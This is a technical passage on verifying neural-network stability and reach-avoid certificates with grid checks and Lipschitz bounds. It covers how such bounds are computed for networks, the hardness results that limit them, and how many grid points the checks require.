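The margin is often zero in stability problems, because the Lyapunov slacks are zero at the rest state. Crandall and colleagues report that some region around the rest state fails the check at any finite resolution, so they start with a separate local analysis there. For the pendulum on the full disc of radius 1, the decrease at distance ρ from upright rest is ρ² and L is 2. With r = 0.01, the slack must exceed 0.02, so every checked point within 0.141 of upright rest fails. Dividing r by four only halves that distance.

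An engineer doesn't know m beforehand and so can't tell which of the three cases applies. But each round narrows the possibilities, whether or not the check passes, because

min g(x_i) − Lr ≤ m ≤ min g(x_i).

These limits differ by Lr, so the proven margin s approaches m as the grid becomes finer. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that the same holds for their check if the uncertainty in their model also shrinks to zero.

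Verifiers can use the result of each check to decide what to do next. Crandall and colleagues divide the state space into tiles. They mark a tile as descendant if V provably falls throughout it and as ascendant if V provably rises throughout it. They subdivide the remaining tiles, which may contain both kinds of point. Badings and colleagues look for hard violations, which are points where the original condition already fails. They return any they find to training, since no refinement can make that candidate pass. If there are none, they split the cells that failed.

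### Refinement inside a training loop

In a learner-verifier loop, the candidate can change after each failed check, so m and L change too. The check passes if r < m/L, so training must increase m/L. Multiplying V by 10 multiplies both the decrease and L by 10, so m/L stays the same. Preciado proves that rescaling a contraction metric in this way does not affect whether the metric passes, as long as the computed bound scales with it.

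Training can appear to make progress by rescaling alone. Suppose the learner must achieve a slack slightly above the last value of Lr. It can do so by multiplying a valid certificate by a larger number, but Lr then grows by the same factor and the check fails again. Preciado constructs an infinite sequence of such failures, although he notes that gradient-based training need not follow it. If the training target is instead fixed below Lr, the training loss can reach zero while the check still rejects the candidate, which leaves no training signal to change it. Lechner and colleagues include the required slack Lr in the training loss and add a term that penalizes a large Lipschitz constant for V.

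Preciado also gives conditions under which a loop on a fixed grid must end. The training target must be at least Lr for every possible candidate, and some candidate must meet it at every point that may enter the training data. After each failed check, the learner must find a candidate that meets the target at all the points collected so far. Each further rejection then adds a new grid point, so a grid of N points allows at most N additions. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't guarantee that the learner finds such a candidate, and N may be enormous.

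### A Lipschitz bound for the decrease condition

The slack in a decrease condition, V(x) − E[V(x⁺)], depends on the certificate V, the controller π and the dynamics f. The next state x⁺ is f(x, π(x), ξ), where ξ is the random disturbance. We can bound the slack's Lipschitz constant using the constants L_V, L_f and L_π of V, f and π, all in the 1-norm. L_f is the Lipschitz constant of f in the state and control input jointly, with ξ fixed.

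Suppose the state moves by a distance δ. The control input then changes by at most L_π δ. The 1-norm adds the changes in all coordinates, so the state and input together change by at most (L_π + 1)δ. The next state therefore changes by at most L_f(L_π + 1)δ, and its value under V by at most L_V L_f(L_π + 1)δ. This holds for every disturbance, so it also holds for the expected value. The first term of the slack, V(x), changes by at most L_V δ. Adding the two gives

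L = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1).

If L_V = 2, L_f = 1.5 and L_π = 3, then L = 2 × (1.5 × 4 + 1) = 14. With a covering radius of 0.01, the slack at every checked point must exceed 0.14. Berkenkamp and colleagues use this formula for L in systems without random disturbances, and Lechner and colleagues use it for supermartingales. The bound L_V must also hold at the next states, some of which may lie outside K.

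The formula can greatly overestimate the slack's Lipschitz constant, because it adds up the largest possible changes and ignores any cancellation between them. In the earlier system x⁺ = (x + 1)/2 with V(x) = x, we have L_V = 1, L_f = 0.5 and no controller, so the formula gives 1.5. The slack is (x − 1)/2, whose Lipschitz constant is only 0.5, because V(x) and V(x⁺) rise together as x increases and most of the change cancels in their difference.

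Badings and colleagues improve the bound in two ways. First, they use separate Lipschitz constants for how the next state responds to the current state and to the control input. If these constants are 1.5 and 0.1, L_f(L_π + 1) = 6 is replaced by 1.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.8, and L falls from 14 to 5.6. A small constant for the control input is plausible when the controller can change the state only slightly in one step. Second, they use interval bound propagation, which passes a box of inputs through a network layer by layer to obtain guaranteed output bounds. This gives a lower bound on V over each cell, so the formula no longer needs the final "+ 1". In the original example, this change alone would reduce L from 14 to 12.

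### Matching the norms

The lemma multiplies L by a distance, so both must use the same norm. If a cubic cell in d dimensions extends a distance w from its centre along each axis, its corners are at distance w from the centre in the maximum norm, w√d in the Euclidean norm and wd in the 1-norm.

Using a cell's half-width w as the covering radius with a 1-norm Lipschitz bound can make the check accept a false inequality. For example, let g(x) = 0.15 − x₁ − x₂ on the two-dimensional cell centred at the origin with w = 0.1. The Lipschitz constant of g in the 1-norm is 1, and the value at the centre is 0.15, which is greater than 1 × 0.1, so the check passes. But g is −0.05 at the corner (0.1, 0.1), so it is not positive on the whole cell. The correct radius is 0.2, the 1-norm distance from the centre to a corner, and with that radius the check fails. In d dimensions, the mistaken check requires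 only 1/d of the slack the proof needs.

The reverse mismatch is safe but needs more cells than necessary. A Lipschitz bound in the maximum norm is also valid in the 1-norm, because the 1-norm of a vector is never smaller. If the engineer has such a bound but uses the radius wd where w would be enough, the cells have to be d times narrower in every direction. The grid then needs dᵈ times as many cells, or 4 times as many in two dimensions and 46,656 times in six.

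Badings and colleagues use 1-norm bounds and cubic cells, and set the cell's half-width w to the permitted 1-norm radius divided by d. Preciado points out that separate slope bounds for each coordinate can give a tighter bound. Suppose g changes by at most 10 per unit of x₁ and 1 per unit of x₂. Over a cell with half-width w, it can change by at most 10w + w = 11w from its value at the centre. A Euclidean bound computed from the same slopes gives about 14.2w, and a 1-norm bound gives 20w. All three bounds are sound, but the first allows the widest cells.

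### A worked example

Badings and colleagues illustrate their Lipschitz bounds with a network small enough to write on one line:

N(x) = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 2 ReLU(−x₁ + x₂).

Let K be the square [−1, 1]², and let g = N + 0.5. N is never negative and is zero at the origin, so m = 0.5. N is also zero throughout the wedge of K where 4x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₁. A verifier that can only evaluate g at chosen points can't derive these facts, so it needs a Lipschitz bound. Multiplying the norms of the two layers gives the bound L = 10 in the 1-norm.

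We divide the square into n by n equal cells and check g at the centre of each. A cell has half-width 1/n, so its corners are at 1-norm distance r = 2/n from the centre, and Lr = 20/n. The check passes if 20/n < 0.5, which means n > 40. The smallest such grid has 41 cells per side and needs 41² = 1,681 checks.

| Cells per side | Checks | Lr | Proven range for m | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 2 | −1.5 to 0.5 | undecided |
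| 20 | 400 | 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | undecided |
| 40 | 1,600 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | g ≥ 0 proved, g > 0 undecided |
| 41 | 1,681 | 0.488 | 0.012 to 0.5 | g > 0 proved |
| 80 | 6,400 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | g > 0 proved |

The smallest checked value is 0.5 in every row, because each of these grids has a cell centre in the wedge. The first grid already finds the true minimum, and the finer grids are needed only to prove that g doesn't fall much lower between the checked points. With 41 cells per side, the proven margin is only 0.012, about one fortieth of the true margin of 0.5. Proving a margin of 0.25 takes nearly four times as many checks. An engineer who mistook the half-width 1/n for the 1-norm radius would stop at 21 cells per side, after 441 checks, which would not prove the conclusion even though it is true.

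Changing the constant 0.5 produces the other two cases. For g = N − 0.5, a single check at the origin gives −0.5 and refutes the inequality. For g = N, the inequality g ≥ 0 follows from the formula because ReLU is never negative. But every grid of this kind has a cell centre where N is zero, so the check cannot prove the inequality with any number of cells.

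## How is a valid Lipschitz bound computed for a neural network?

The grid in the last example needed 1,681 checks because it used a Lipschitz bound of L = 10. The network's output never changes by more than 4 per unit of 1-norm distance, so L = 4 is also valid, and with it a grid of 289 cells is enough. Loose bounds are even worse for a decrease condition, because the formula L = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1) multiplies the certificate's bound by the controller's. The bound must also be quick to compute, since a learner-verifier loop needs a new one every time training changes the networks.

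### Why a finite constant exists

Suppose g is continuously differentiable on a compact set K that is also convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two points of K lies in K. The length of the gradient is then a continuous function on K, so by the extreme value theorem it has a largest value M. For any x and y in K, the mean value theorem gives a point z on the segment between them with

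g(y) − g(x) = ∇g(z)·(y − x), and therefore |g(y) − g(x)| ≤ M‖x − y‖.

So M is a Lipschitz bound. If K has interior points, M is the Lipschitz constant itself, because a short step in the steepest direction changes g at a rate as close to M as we like. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) also gives the largest gradient norm as the exact constant on a convex domain.

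The norm used to measure the gradient depends on the norm used to measure distances between inputs. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) pairs 1-norm distances with the gradient's maximum norm, maximum-norm distances with the gradient's 1-norm, and Euclidean distances with the gradient's Euclidean norm. The first pairing holds because a step of 1-norm length 1 changes the function most when it moves only along the steepest coordinate. A function with constant gradient (4, −1) has Lipschitz constant 4 for 1-norm distances, about 4.12 for Euclidean distances and 5 for maximum-norm distances.

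On a set that isn't convex, the Lipschitz constant can be larger than the largest gradient. Let g be 0 on [0, 1] and 1 on [1.01, 2]. Its gradient is zero everywhere on this compact set, but its Lipschitz constant is 100. The pendulum's ring isn't convex, so we can bound the gradient over the whole disc or over each cell, which is a box. Both are convex, and a bound on each cell is enough because the grid lemma only compares a checked point with other points in its own cell.

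A ReLU network has no gradient at its kinks, but it consists of finitely many affine pieces. The segment from x to y crosses some of these pieces, and within each one the output changes by at most that piece's gradient norm times the length of the segment inside it. These lengths add up to ‖x − y‖, so the largest gradient norm among the pieces is a Lipschitz bound. Luo and colleagues treat the kinks with Clarke's generalised gradient, which at each point contains the limits of nearby gradients and all weighted averages of those limits. The kinks can't raise the bound, because a weighted average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them.

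For the example network N(x) = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 2 ReLU(−x₁ + x₂), we can list the gradient of each linear piece. It is (2, 1) where both units are on, (4, −1) where only the first is on, (−2, 2) where only the second is on, and (0, 0) where both are off. The largest absolute entry is 4, so the exact Lipschitz constant in the 1-norm is 4. But a network with k ReLU units can have up to 2ᵏ on-off patterns, so this method is practical only for very small networks.

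If the slack function contains the gradient of V, as the continuous-time decrease −∇V(x)·f(x) does, the slack function's gradient contains second derivatives of V. The argument then requires V to be twice continuously differentiable, and a bound on the gradient of V alone is not enough.

### Attention needs a bounded region

The attention layers of transformers have a finite Lipschitz constant on a compact set but none on all of space. An attention layer replaces each item in a sequence by a weighted average of all the items, and it computes the weights from products of the items. Take a sequence of two numbers a and b, with all trained weights equal to 1. The layer replaces a by

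pa + (1 − p)b, where p = 1/(1 + exp(ab − a²)).

At a = 0, the slope of this output with respect to a is ½ + b²/4. This is 25.5 for b = 10 and about 2,500 for b = 100, and it grows without limit as b increases, so no single L works for every b. If we restrict a and b to a bounded closed interval, the layer is smooth on a compact convex set and the previous argument gives a finite constant.

The derivative of dot-product attention is unbounded in every p-norm, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of Lipschitz-bounded networks. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) excludes attention-based networks for this reason. Some designers replace the dot product with a negative squared distance, which makes attention Lipschitz, but Brau and colleagues note that the resulting bound gets worse as the sequence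 gets longer.

Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, divides by the standard deviation of the entries in a token's vector. This standard deviation can approach zero within a compact set, and the slope of the layer then grows without limit unless the designer adds a small positive constant to the denominator.

### Multiplying the layers

The oldest method for a whole network uses the rule for compositions. If one function stretches distances by at most a factor of 5 and the next by at most a factor of 2, their composition stretches them by at most a factor of 10. Szegedy and colleagues applied this rule to neural networks in 2014, and Brau and colleagues report that the resulting bounds for image classifiers were particularly large.

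For a layer Wx + b, the factor is the norm of W. In the 1-norm, this is the largest sum of absolute values in any column. In the Euclidean norm, it is the largest singular value, which programs often estimate with the power method. This method approaches the singular value from below, so stopping it early gives a number too small to be a bound. Brau and colleagues recommend methods such as Gram iteration, which approach the singular value from above.

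The product also includes the Lipschitz constant of each activation, which is 1 for ReLU and tanh. Luo and colleagues prove that the exact constant is ¼ for the sigmoid and ½ for the softmax, where some earlier papers gave 1. Using 1 still gives a valid bound, but for a network with three layers of sigmoids, that bound is 64 times larger than the one using ¼.

The example network has the weight matrices

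A₁ = (4, −1; −1, 1) and A₂ = (1, 2),

where the semicolon separates the rows. The columns of A₁ have absolute sums 5 and 2, and those of A₂ have 1 and 2. The product of the largest sums is 5 × 2 = 10.

The first factor, 5, is the sum of the strengths with which x₁ acts on the two hidden units, 4 on the first and 1 on the second. The second factor, 2, is the output weight of the second unit. Multiplying them counts the whole effect of x₁ as if it went through the second unit, when most of it goes through the first, whose output weight is only 1. The calculation also leaves out the signs, although the two units partly cancel each other. Errors like these multiply with depth. If each of ten layers has a factor twice as large as it needs to be, the product is 1,024 times too large.

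Different weights can represent the same function but give different products. For example, we can halve a ReLU unit's incoming weights and double its outgoing weight without changing the function. If we do this to the first hidden unit, the matrices become (2, −0.5; −1, 1) and (2, 2), and the product falls from 10 to 3 × 2 = 6.

### Weighted norms

Badings and colleagues find the best such scaling automatically. They measure distances at each layer with a weighted 1-norm, which multiplies the change in each unit by a positive weight before adding. Their algorithm chooses the weights from the output back to the input:

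1. Give each output of the network the weight 1.
2. For each column of the last matrix, multiply each absolute entry by the weight of the unit it feeds into, and add the results. Call the largest of these column sums K.
3. Divide every column sum by K. The quotients are the weights of the units one layer earlier, and the largest of them is 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the matrix before, until the input layer has weights. The product of all the values of K is the Lipschitz bound.

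In the example, the column sums of A₂ are 1 and 2, so K = 2 and the hidden units get weights ½ and 1. The weighted column sums of A₁ are ½ × 4 + 1 × 1 = 3 and ½ × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1.5, so K = 3 and the inputs get weights 1 and ½. The bound is 2 × 3 = 6.

By construction, each matrix stretches weighted distances by at most its K. The activations act on each unit separately with a slope of at most 1, so they can't increase a weighted distance. The input weights are at most 1, so the weighted distance between two inputs is at most their ordinary 1-norm distance. Badings and colleagues prove that no other choice of weights gives a smaller product.

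The weights also give a separate slope bound for each input coordinate. To compute it, multiply the absolute weights along each path from that input to the output, then add the products. For x₁, the path through the first unit contributes 4 × 1 and the path through the second contributes 1 × 2, so the bound is 6. The bound for x₂ is 3. The output can then change by at most 6w + 3w = 9w in a cell of half-width w, compared with 12w using the single bound 6. For g = N + 0.5, this reduces the number of checks from 625 to 361.

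### Averaged activations

Weighted norms still ignore the signs of the weights. Badings and colleagues recover some of the cancellation with a method from earlier work on averaged operators. It starts from the identity

ReLU(z) = ½z + ½|z|.

Substituting this into the network splits it into two halves:

N(x) = ½A₂A₁x + ½A₂|A₁x|.

The first half is linear, so we can multiply its matrices before taking absolute values. This gives A₂A₁ = (2, 1), with norm 2. In the second half, the absolute value has Lipschitz constant 1, so any layer product is a valid bound. The plain product gives ½(2 + 10) = 6, and weighted norms give ½(2 + 6) = 4, which is the exact constant in this norm.

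The same method works for any activation whose slope lies between 0 and 1, including tanh and the sigmoid. In a deeper network we split every hidden layer, so the bound for n weight matrices is the average of 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms. Each term is at most the layer product, so the average is never a worse bound than the layer product. The networks of Badings and colleagues have four matrices and thus eight terms, but a network with eleven matrices would have 1,024.

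### Semidefinite programs

Another approach is to search for an algebraic proof of the Lipschitz inequality. Zhou and colleagues credit Fazlyab and colleagues with using semidefinite programming to obtain tight bounds this way. A semidefinite program optimises a linear quantity while requiring a matrix to be positive semidefinite, meaning the quadratic expression it defines is never negative.

Let d be the difference between two inputs of the example network, and v = A₁d the resulting change in the inputs of the two ReLU units. Let p be the change in their outputs. Since the slope of ReLU is between 0 and 1, each pᵢ lies between 0 and vᵢ, so pᵢ(vᵢ − pᵢ) ≥ 0. The network's output changes by p₁ + 2p₂. We look for the smallest L² for which there are multipliers λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0 such that

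L²‖d‖² − (p₁ + 2p₂)² ≥ 2λ₁p₁(v₁ − p₁) + 2λ₂p₂(v₂ − p₂)

for all d and p. The right side is never negative for changes that the network can produce. The left side is then not negative either, which proves that L is a Euclidean Lipschitz bound.

The answer here is L² = 17, with λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 6.8. With q = (p₁, 6.8p₂), the left side minus the right side equals

17‖d − A₁ᵀq/17‖² + 4.16p₂²,

which is a sum of squares. The bound √17 ≈ 4.12 is exact, because the gradient (4, −1) has this length. The Euclidean layer product is 9.62.

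| Method | Norm | Bound L | Checks needed for N + 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 1-norm | 10 | 1,681 |
| Weighted norms | 1-norm | 6 | 625 |
| Averaged activations | 1-norm | 6 | 625 |
| Both together | 1-norm | 4 (exact) | 289 |
| Layer product | Euclidean | 9.62 | 784 |
| Semidefinite program | Euclidean | 4.12 (exact) | 144 |

The semidefinite bound is slightly above 4 but needs half as many checks, because a square cell has a smaller covering radius in the Euclidean norm. In general, the method doesn't give the exact constant, since it uses only the fact that each slope lies between 0 and 1 and ignores which combinations can occur. The matrix also has a row for every input and every hidden unit, and the computation needed to solve the program grows steeply with its size.

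### Exact methods and their running time

Branch-and-bound methods tighten an upper and a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. They represent the slope of each ReLU unit as 1 if the unit is provably on throughout the region, 0 if it is provably off, and the interval [0, 1] if it is undecided. Passing these values through the chain rule produces a box that contains every gradient, and the largest norm in the box is an upper bound on the constant. The norm of the gradient at any point in the region is a lower bound. If the two bounds differ, the method splits the region in two, with an undecided unit on in one part and off in the other, and bounds each part separately.

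For the example network, the gradient is (4s₁ − 2s₂, −s₁ + 2s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of the two units. Its first entry lies between −2 and 4, and its second between −1 and 2, so the upper bound is 4. At the point (1, 0) the gradient is (4, −1), so 4 is also a lower bound and the method stops without splitting. In deeper networks the intervals widen from layer to layer, and the method may need very many splits.

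LipBaB, a program by Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, computes the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network and can return a valid bound if the user stops it early. Badings and colleagues compared it with their own method on the final networks from their experiments. Their method took 0.2 seconds on its first call and 0.0002 seconds after that. LipBaB took 0.5 seconds to return its first bound, which was on average 40 per cent larger than theirs, and it usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a smaller bound than theirs.

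With enough time, LipBaB can give much tighter bounds than the fast method. For one group of controllers, it found the exact constant, 0.88 on average, in 435 seconds, while the fast method gave a bound of 1.67. For one group of certificate networks, it reached its ten-minute limit with a bound of 56.9, looser than the fast method's 39.1. Its lower bound for those networks was only 5.6, so the true constants may have been as little as one seventh of the best proven upper bound.

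Badings and colleagues prefer the fast method because a typical run has 3 to 10 verifier rounds of about 20 seconds each, and better bounds may not make up for several minutes of extra computation. Their reasoning is convincing when the loop rejects many candidates. But if the final check of one fixed candidate takes hours, halving the bound would be worth ten minutes of computation.

Zhou and colleagues give an algorithm that encloses Clarke's gradient in intervals. They prove that it is sound, and that it converges to the Lipschitz constant for differentiable networks and for ReLU networks in general position. They describe it as validated but not scalable, in contrast to fast statistical estimates such as CLEVER, which can fall below the true constant. A slow but proven method can reveal such underestimates on small networks.

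### What the hardness results rule out

Virmaux and Scaman showed in 2018 that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. Zhou and colleagues, citing Jordan and Dimakis, add that the constant is strongly inapproximable. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no fast algorithm can guarantee a good approximation for every ReLU network, so the weighted-norm algorithm, which is fast, must give a bound that is far too high for some networks.

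One might hope that restricting the kind of network would help. Input-convex networks, whose weights force the output to be a convex function of the input, are a natural candidate because a convex function is easy to minimise. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, consider the simplest ones,

f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + … + ReLU(aₙ·x).

The Euclidean Lipschitz constant of f is the length of the longest vector we can make by adding some of the vectors a₁, …, aₙ. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that deciding whether this length reaches a given threshold is NP-complete.

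They also prove that the problem is W[1]-hard in the input dimension d. Algorithms that take nᵈ and 2ᵈn steps are both polynomial in n when d is fixed, but for d = 6 inputs and n = 128 hidden units, the first takes about 4 trillion steps and the second about 8,000. Unless a standard conjecture of complexity theory is false, no exact algorithm can keep the exponent of n independent of d, as the second does, whatever function of d replaces 2ᵈ. The same conjecture rules out approximation schemes whose running time grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks, with an exponent independent of d.

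Enumeration is still feasible in low dimensions. With 128 hidden units, there are at most 256 candidate vectors for a system with two state variables, like the pendulum, but about 530 million for one with six, like the satellite. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* proves a similar result for checking a network's outputs directly. For a network with one hidden layer, the time this takes grows polynomially with the number of units if the input dimension is fixed, but exponentially with the dimension. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana also note that if the permitted error is fixed, say at 10 per cent, there are algorithms for their networks whose running time has an exponent that does not grow with d.

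The hardness result applies only to the Euclidean norm. In the 1-norm, the constant of the same networks is easy to compute. We need the largest absolute entry in any sum of a subset of the vectors. For each coordinate, we find the largest absolute value by adding either all the positive entries or all the negative ones.

A certificate needs only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant to be sound. None of these results rules out computing one quickly, and for a particular network the bound may be close to the exact constant.

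### Networks with a known bound by design

A designer can also build a network whose layer product is known to be 1, rather than bounding a finished one. Multiplying its output by a chosen number then gives any desired Lipschitz bound. In the Euclidean norm, the usual building block is an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of every vector. Such a matrix stretches no direction more than any other, so the mismatch between layers that made the product loose in the example can't arise. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* relies on this property when it uses the layer product as a meaningful bound.

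Brau and colleagues sort the designs by where they impose the constraint. Some add a penalty to the training loss that is zero when the matrix W is orthogonal. Training brings W close to orthogonal but rarely makes it exactly so, and the engineer still has to compute its actual norm afterwards.

Other designs let training adjust an unconstrained matrix θ and convert it into an orthogonal one by a fixed formula, such as exp(θ − θᵀ). In two dimensions, this formula produces a rotation for every θ. The converted matrix is orthogonal at every training step, but the conversion adds computation to each one.

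The third option is to change the optimiser so that it moves only within the set of orthogonal matrices. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) does this with a short approximation of the matrix exponential, which adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. Small errors accumulate, so *LipNeXt* resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch.

Constraining every layer may also exclude useful functions. The function |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, but if it is written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), multiplying the layers' Euclidean Lipschitz constants gives 2. Brau and colleagues report that a ReLU network with norm-constrained layers can't represent |x| while preserving the length of the gradient. One remedy is to replace ReLU with an activation that sorts groups of values, and another is to use residual layers, which add a correction to their input. For example,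 x − 2 ReLU(x) equals −|x|, which has Lipschitz constant 1, although adding the constants of the two terms gives 3. According to the review, Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that residual ReLU networks with Lipschitz constant 1 can approximate every scalar function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a compact set.

That result matters for certificates because they are scalar functions on compact sets. Suppose a Lipschitz function V satisfies a discrete-time decrease condition with margin m, and the next states also stay in the compact set. If a network approximates V to within m/4 everywhere on the set, replacing V with the network changes V(x) and E[V(x⁺)] by at most m/4 each, so the condition still holds with a margin of at least m/2. Therefore, if such a V exists, a suitably scaled network of this kind can also satisfy the condition.

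But the designer can't choose the scale freely. Badings and colleagues point out that a certificate for a reach-avoid probability of 95 per cent must rise from at most 1 on the starting states to at least 20 on the unsafe states. If these sets are 0.5 apart, the certificate's Lipschitz constant must be at least 38, no matter how we build the network.

### A classifier's robustness radius is a grid check with one point

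Most research on these designs concerns image classifiers. A classifier computes a score Fⱼ(x) for each class j and chooses the class with the highest score. Suppose it assigns the image x to class y. For any other image x′, let

g(x′) = F_y(x′) − max Fⱼ(x′), with the maximum over the other classes j.

The classifier still chooses y wherever g is positive. If the vector of scores has Euclidean Lipschitz bound L, then g has the bound √2 L, because it depends on the difference between two scores. Let K be the ball of radius ε around x, and let x be the only checked point. The covering radius is then ε, and the grid lemma proves that the class stays the same throughout the ball if

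g(x) > √2 L ε, or equivalently ε < g(x)/(√2 L).

This is the certified radius in the review by Brau and colleagues. Computing it takes one evaluation of the network, however many pixels the image has. But the guarantee covers only this ball, and it doesn't establish that y is the correct class.

A large g(x) means little unless L is known. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on an image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. For an ordinary ResNet-56, g(x) is 10.2, but g falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. For a network with L = 1, g(x) is only 0.34, but the certified radius is about 0.24.

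The Lipschitz constraint usually lowers accuracy. Hu and colleagues report that earlier Lipschitz-bounded models often underfit even CIFAR-100, an image data set with 100 classes, and did much worse on the larger ImageNet. Most of these models had at most 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. LipNeXt has versions with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and its results kept improving with size. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. On ImageNet, LipNeXt improves on the certified robust accuracy of earlier Lipschitz-bounded models by up to 8% at a radius of 1. This comparison doesn't measure how much the constraint still lowers accuracy relative to an unconstrained network.

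Brau and colleagues deliberately don't rank the designs by performance, but they note that training for larger certified radii lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. They know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

These losses may not occur in neural certificates, which often have only two to six inputs and don't have to fit a large set of labelled images. A constrained design is worth using for a certificate when it raises the ratio m/L, even if an unconstrained network could achieve a larger margin.

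## How many points must be checked?

The ratio m/L determines how many points a grid check needs. From a point where g equals the margin m, we have to move a distance of at least m/L before g can reach zero. The grid lemma therefore applies once every point of the region is closer than m/L to a checked point. The number of checks this requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

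### The size of a uniform grid

Let K be a cube of side s in d dimensions, with distances in the maximum norm. We divide each side into n equal parts and check the centre of every cell. The covering radius is then r = s/(2n). The check is certain to pass once Lr < m, which means n > sL/(2m). The number of checks is therefore about

N = (sL/2m)ᵈ.

For s = 2, L = 10 and m = 0.1, the number in brackets is 100, so the strict inequality requires 101 cells per side.

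| State variables d | Checks | Time at a million checks per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 10⁴ | 0.01 seconds |
| 4 | about 10⁸ | under 2 minutes |
| 6 | about 10¹² | 12 days |

The pendulum has two state variables and the satellite in the first section has six. With eight state variables, the same check would take about 340 years. A learner-verifier loop may also have to repeat the check for every new candidate.

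Rescaling g does not reduce the number of cells needed, because it leaves m/L unchanged. Changing the units of the state doesn't either, because going from metres to centimetres multiplies s by 100 and divides L by 100, which leaves sL unchanged. A large margin alone therefore doesn't mean that few cells are needed. For example, a certificate with m = 5 and L = 1,000 needs twice as many cells per side as one with m = 0.1 and L = 10.

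Doubling m/L divides the number of checks by 2ᵈ, which is 4 in two dimensions and 64 in six. In an earlier example, using separate constants for the state and the control input reduced L from 14 to 5.6. In six dimensions, this reduction would divide the number of checks by 244.

Stretching the cells along one coordinate can reduce the number needed when g is more sensitive to some variables than to others. Suppose g changes by at most 10 per unit of x₁ and 1 per unit of x₂, with s = 2 and m = 0.1 again. Square cells need a half-width below m/11, so covering the square takes about 12,100 of them. Rectangles with half-widths m/20 and m/2 give the same bound on the change in g, since 10 × m/20 + m/2 = m, but only about 4,000 are needed.

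### Why a flat slack function needs the full grid

Now suppose a verifier knows nothing about g except a bound L and the values v₁, …, v_N at the checked points. The lowest function that fits this information is

h(x) = max over i of (vᵢ − L‖x − xᵢ‖).

The function h has Lipschitz bound L and equals vᵢ at each xᵢ. If some point y is at least vᵢ/L away from every xᵢ, then h(y) is zero or negative. Since g and h have the same values at the checked points and the same Lipschitz bound, the verifier cannot distinguish them and so cannot soundly accept g. A check that returns v therefore proves that g is positive only within the ball of radius v/L around the checked point, and a proof for all of K needs enough of these balls to cover it.

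If g equals m everywhere, each of these balls is a cube of side 2m/L and volume (2m/L)ᵈ. The volume of K is sᵈ, so we need at least (sL/2m)ᵈ checks. The uniform grid is optimal for a constant slack function, apart from rounding. Choosing each point based on earlier results doesn't help, because every check gives the same value, m.

Lecture slides by the mathematician Yurii Nesterov give a similar argument for finding the minimum of a function on the unit cube to within ε. Suppose every evaluation returns 0. If we divide the cube into pᵈ smaller cubes and evaluate the function at fewer than pᵈ points, at least one small cube contains none of those points, and the function could fall to −L/(2p) at its centre. Some functions therefore require at least (L/2ε)ᵈ evaluations. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge show that a grid needs at most (⌊L/2ε⌋ + 2)ᵈ, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.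 For L = 10 and ε = 0.1, these bounds are 50ᵈ and 52ᵈ, so even in six dimensions they differ by less than 30 per cent.

These lower bounds assume that the verifier uses only function values and one global Lipschitz bound. A verifier that reads the network's weights can compute a bound for each cell and may need far fewer cells. The count for a constant slack also gives little information about functions that are close to their minimum in only a small part of K.

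### Larger steps where the slack is large

Consider g(x) = 0.01 + |x|/2 on [−1, 1], with L = 1 as the known bound. The margin is 0.01, so a grid sized from the margin needs 101 cells. (With an even number of cells, no centre lies at 0, and 52 are enough.) But g is 0.51 at the ends of the interval, and a single check there clears a distance of 0.51. Nine checks can prove that g is positive on the whole interval:

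| Checked points | Value of g | Cleared on the positive side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 to 0.01 |
| ±0.039 | 0.0295 | 0.0095 to 0.0685 |
| ±0.155 | 0.0875 | 0.0675 to 0.2425 |
| ±0.48 | 0.25 | 0.23 to 0.73 |
| ±1 | 0.51 | 0.49 to 1 |

The cleared intervals overlap, and the negative side is a mirror image. We chose these points using the formula for g, but a verifier without the formula must find good points as it runs.

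A simple method starts with the whole interval and halves every piece whose centre fails the test g > Lr. In this example, it takes 23 checks, of which 12 pass. The resulting pieces are short near 0 and long near the ends.

The method that S. A. Piyavskii and Bruno Shubert each published in 1972 uses the values already found to choose each new point. After every check, it computes the function h above, the lowest one that fits the values so far. It next checks the point where h is smallest, since g could be lowest there. If the smallest value of h is positive, g is positive everywhere and the search ends. If g is zero or negative at a checked point, the inequality is false. The original method maximises a function, so we apply it to −g.

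In one dimension, the graph of h looks like a saw. Between neighbouring points a < b with values u and v, its lowest point is at

(a + b)/2 + (u − v)/(2L), at height (u + v)/2 − L(b − a)/2.

The method first checks 0, where g is 0.01, then −1 and 1, where g is 0.51. Between 0 and 1, h is now lowest at 0.25, where it is −0.24. The method checks that point next. There g is 0.135, which leaves h with two shallower dips, at 0.0625 and 0.4375. After 13 checks in all, h is at least 0.006 everywhere, which completes the proof.

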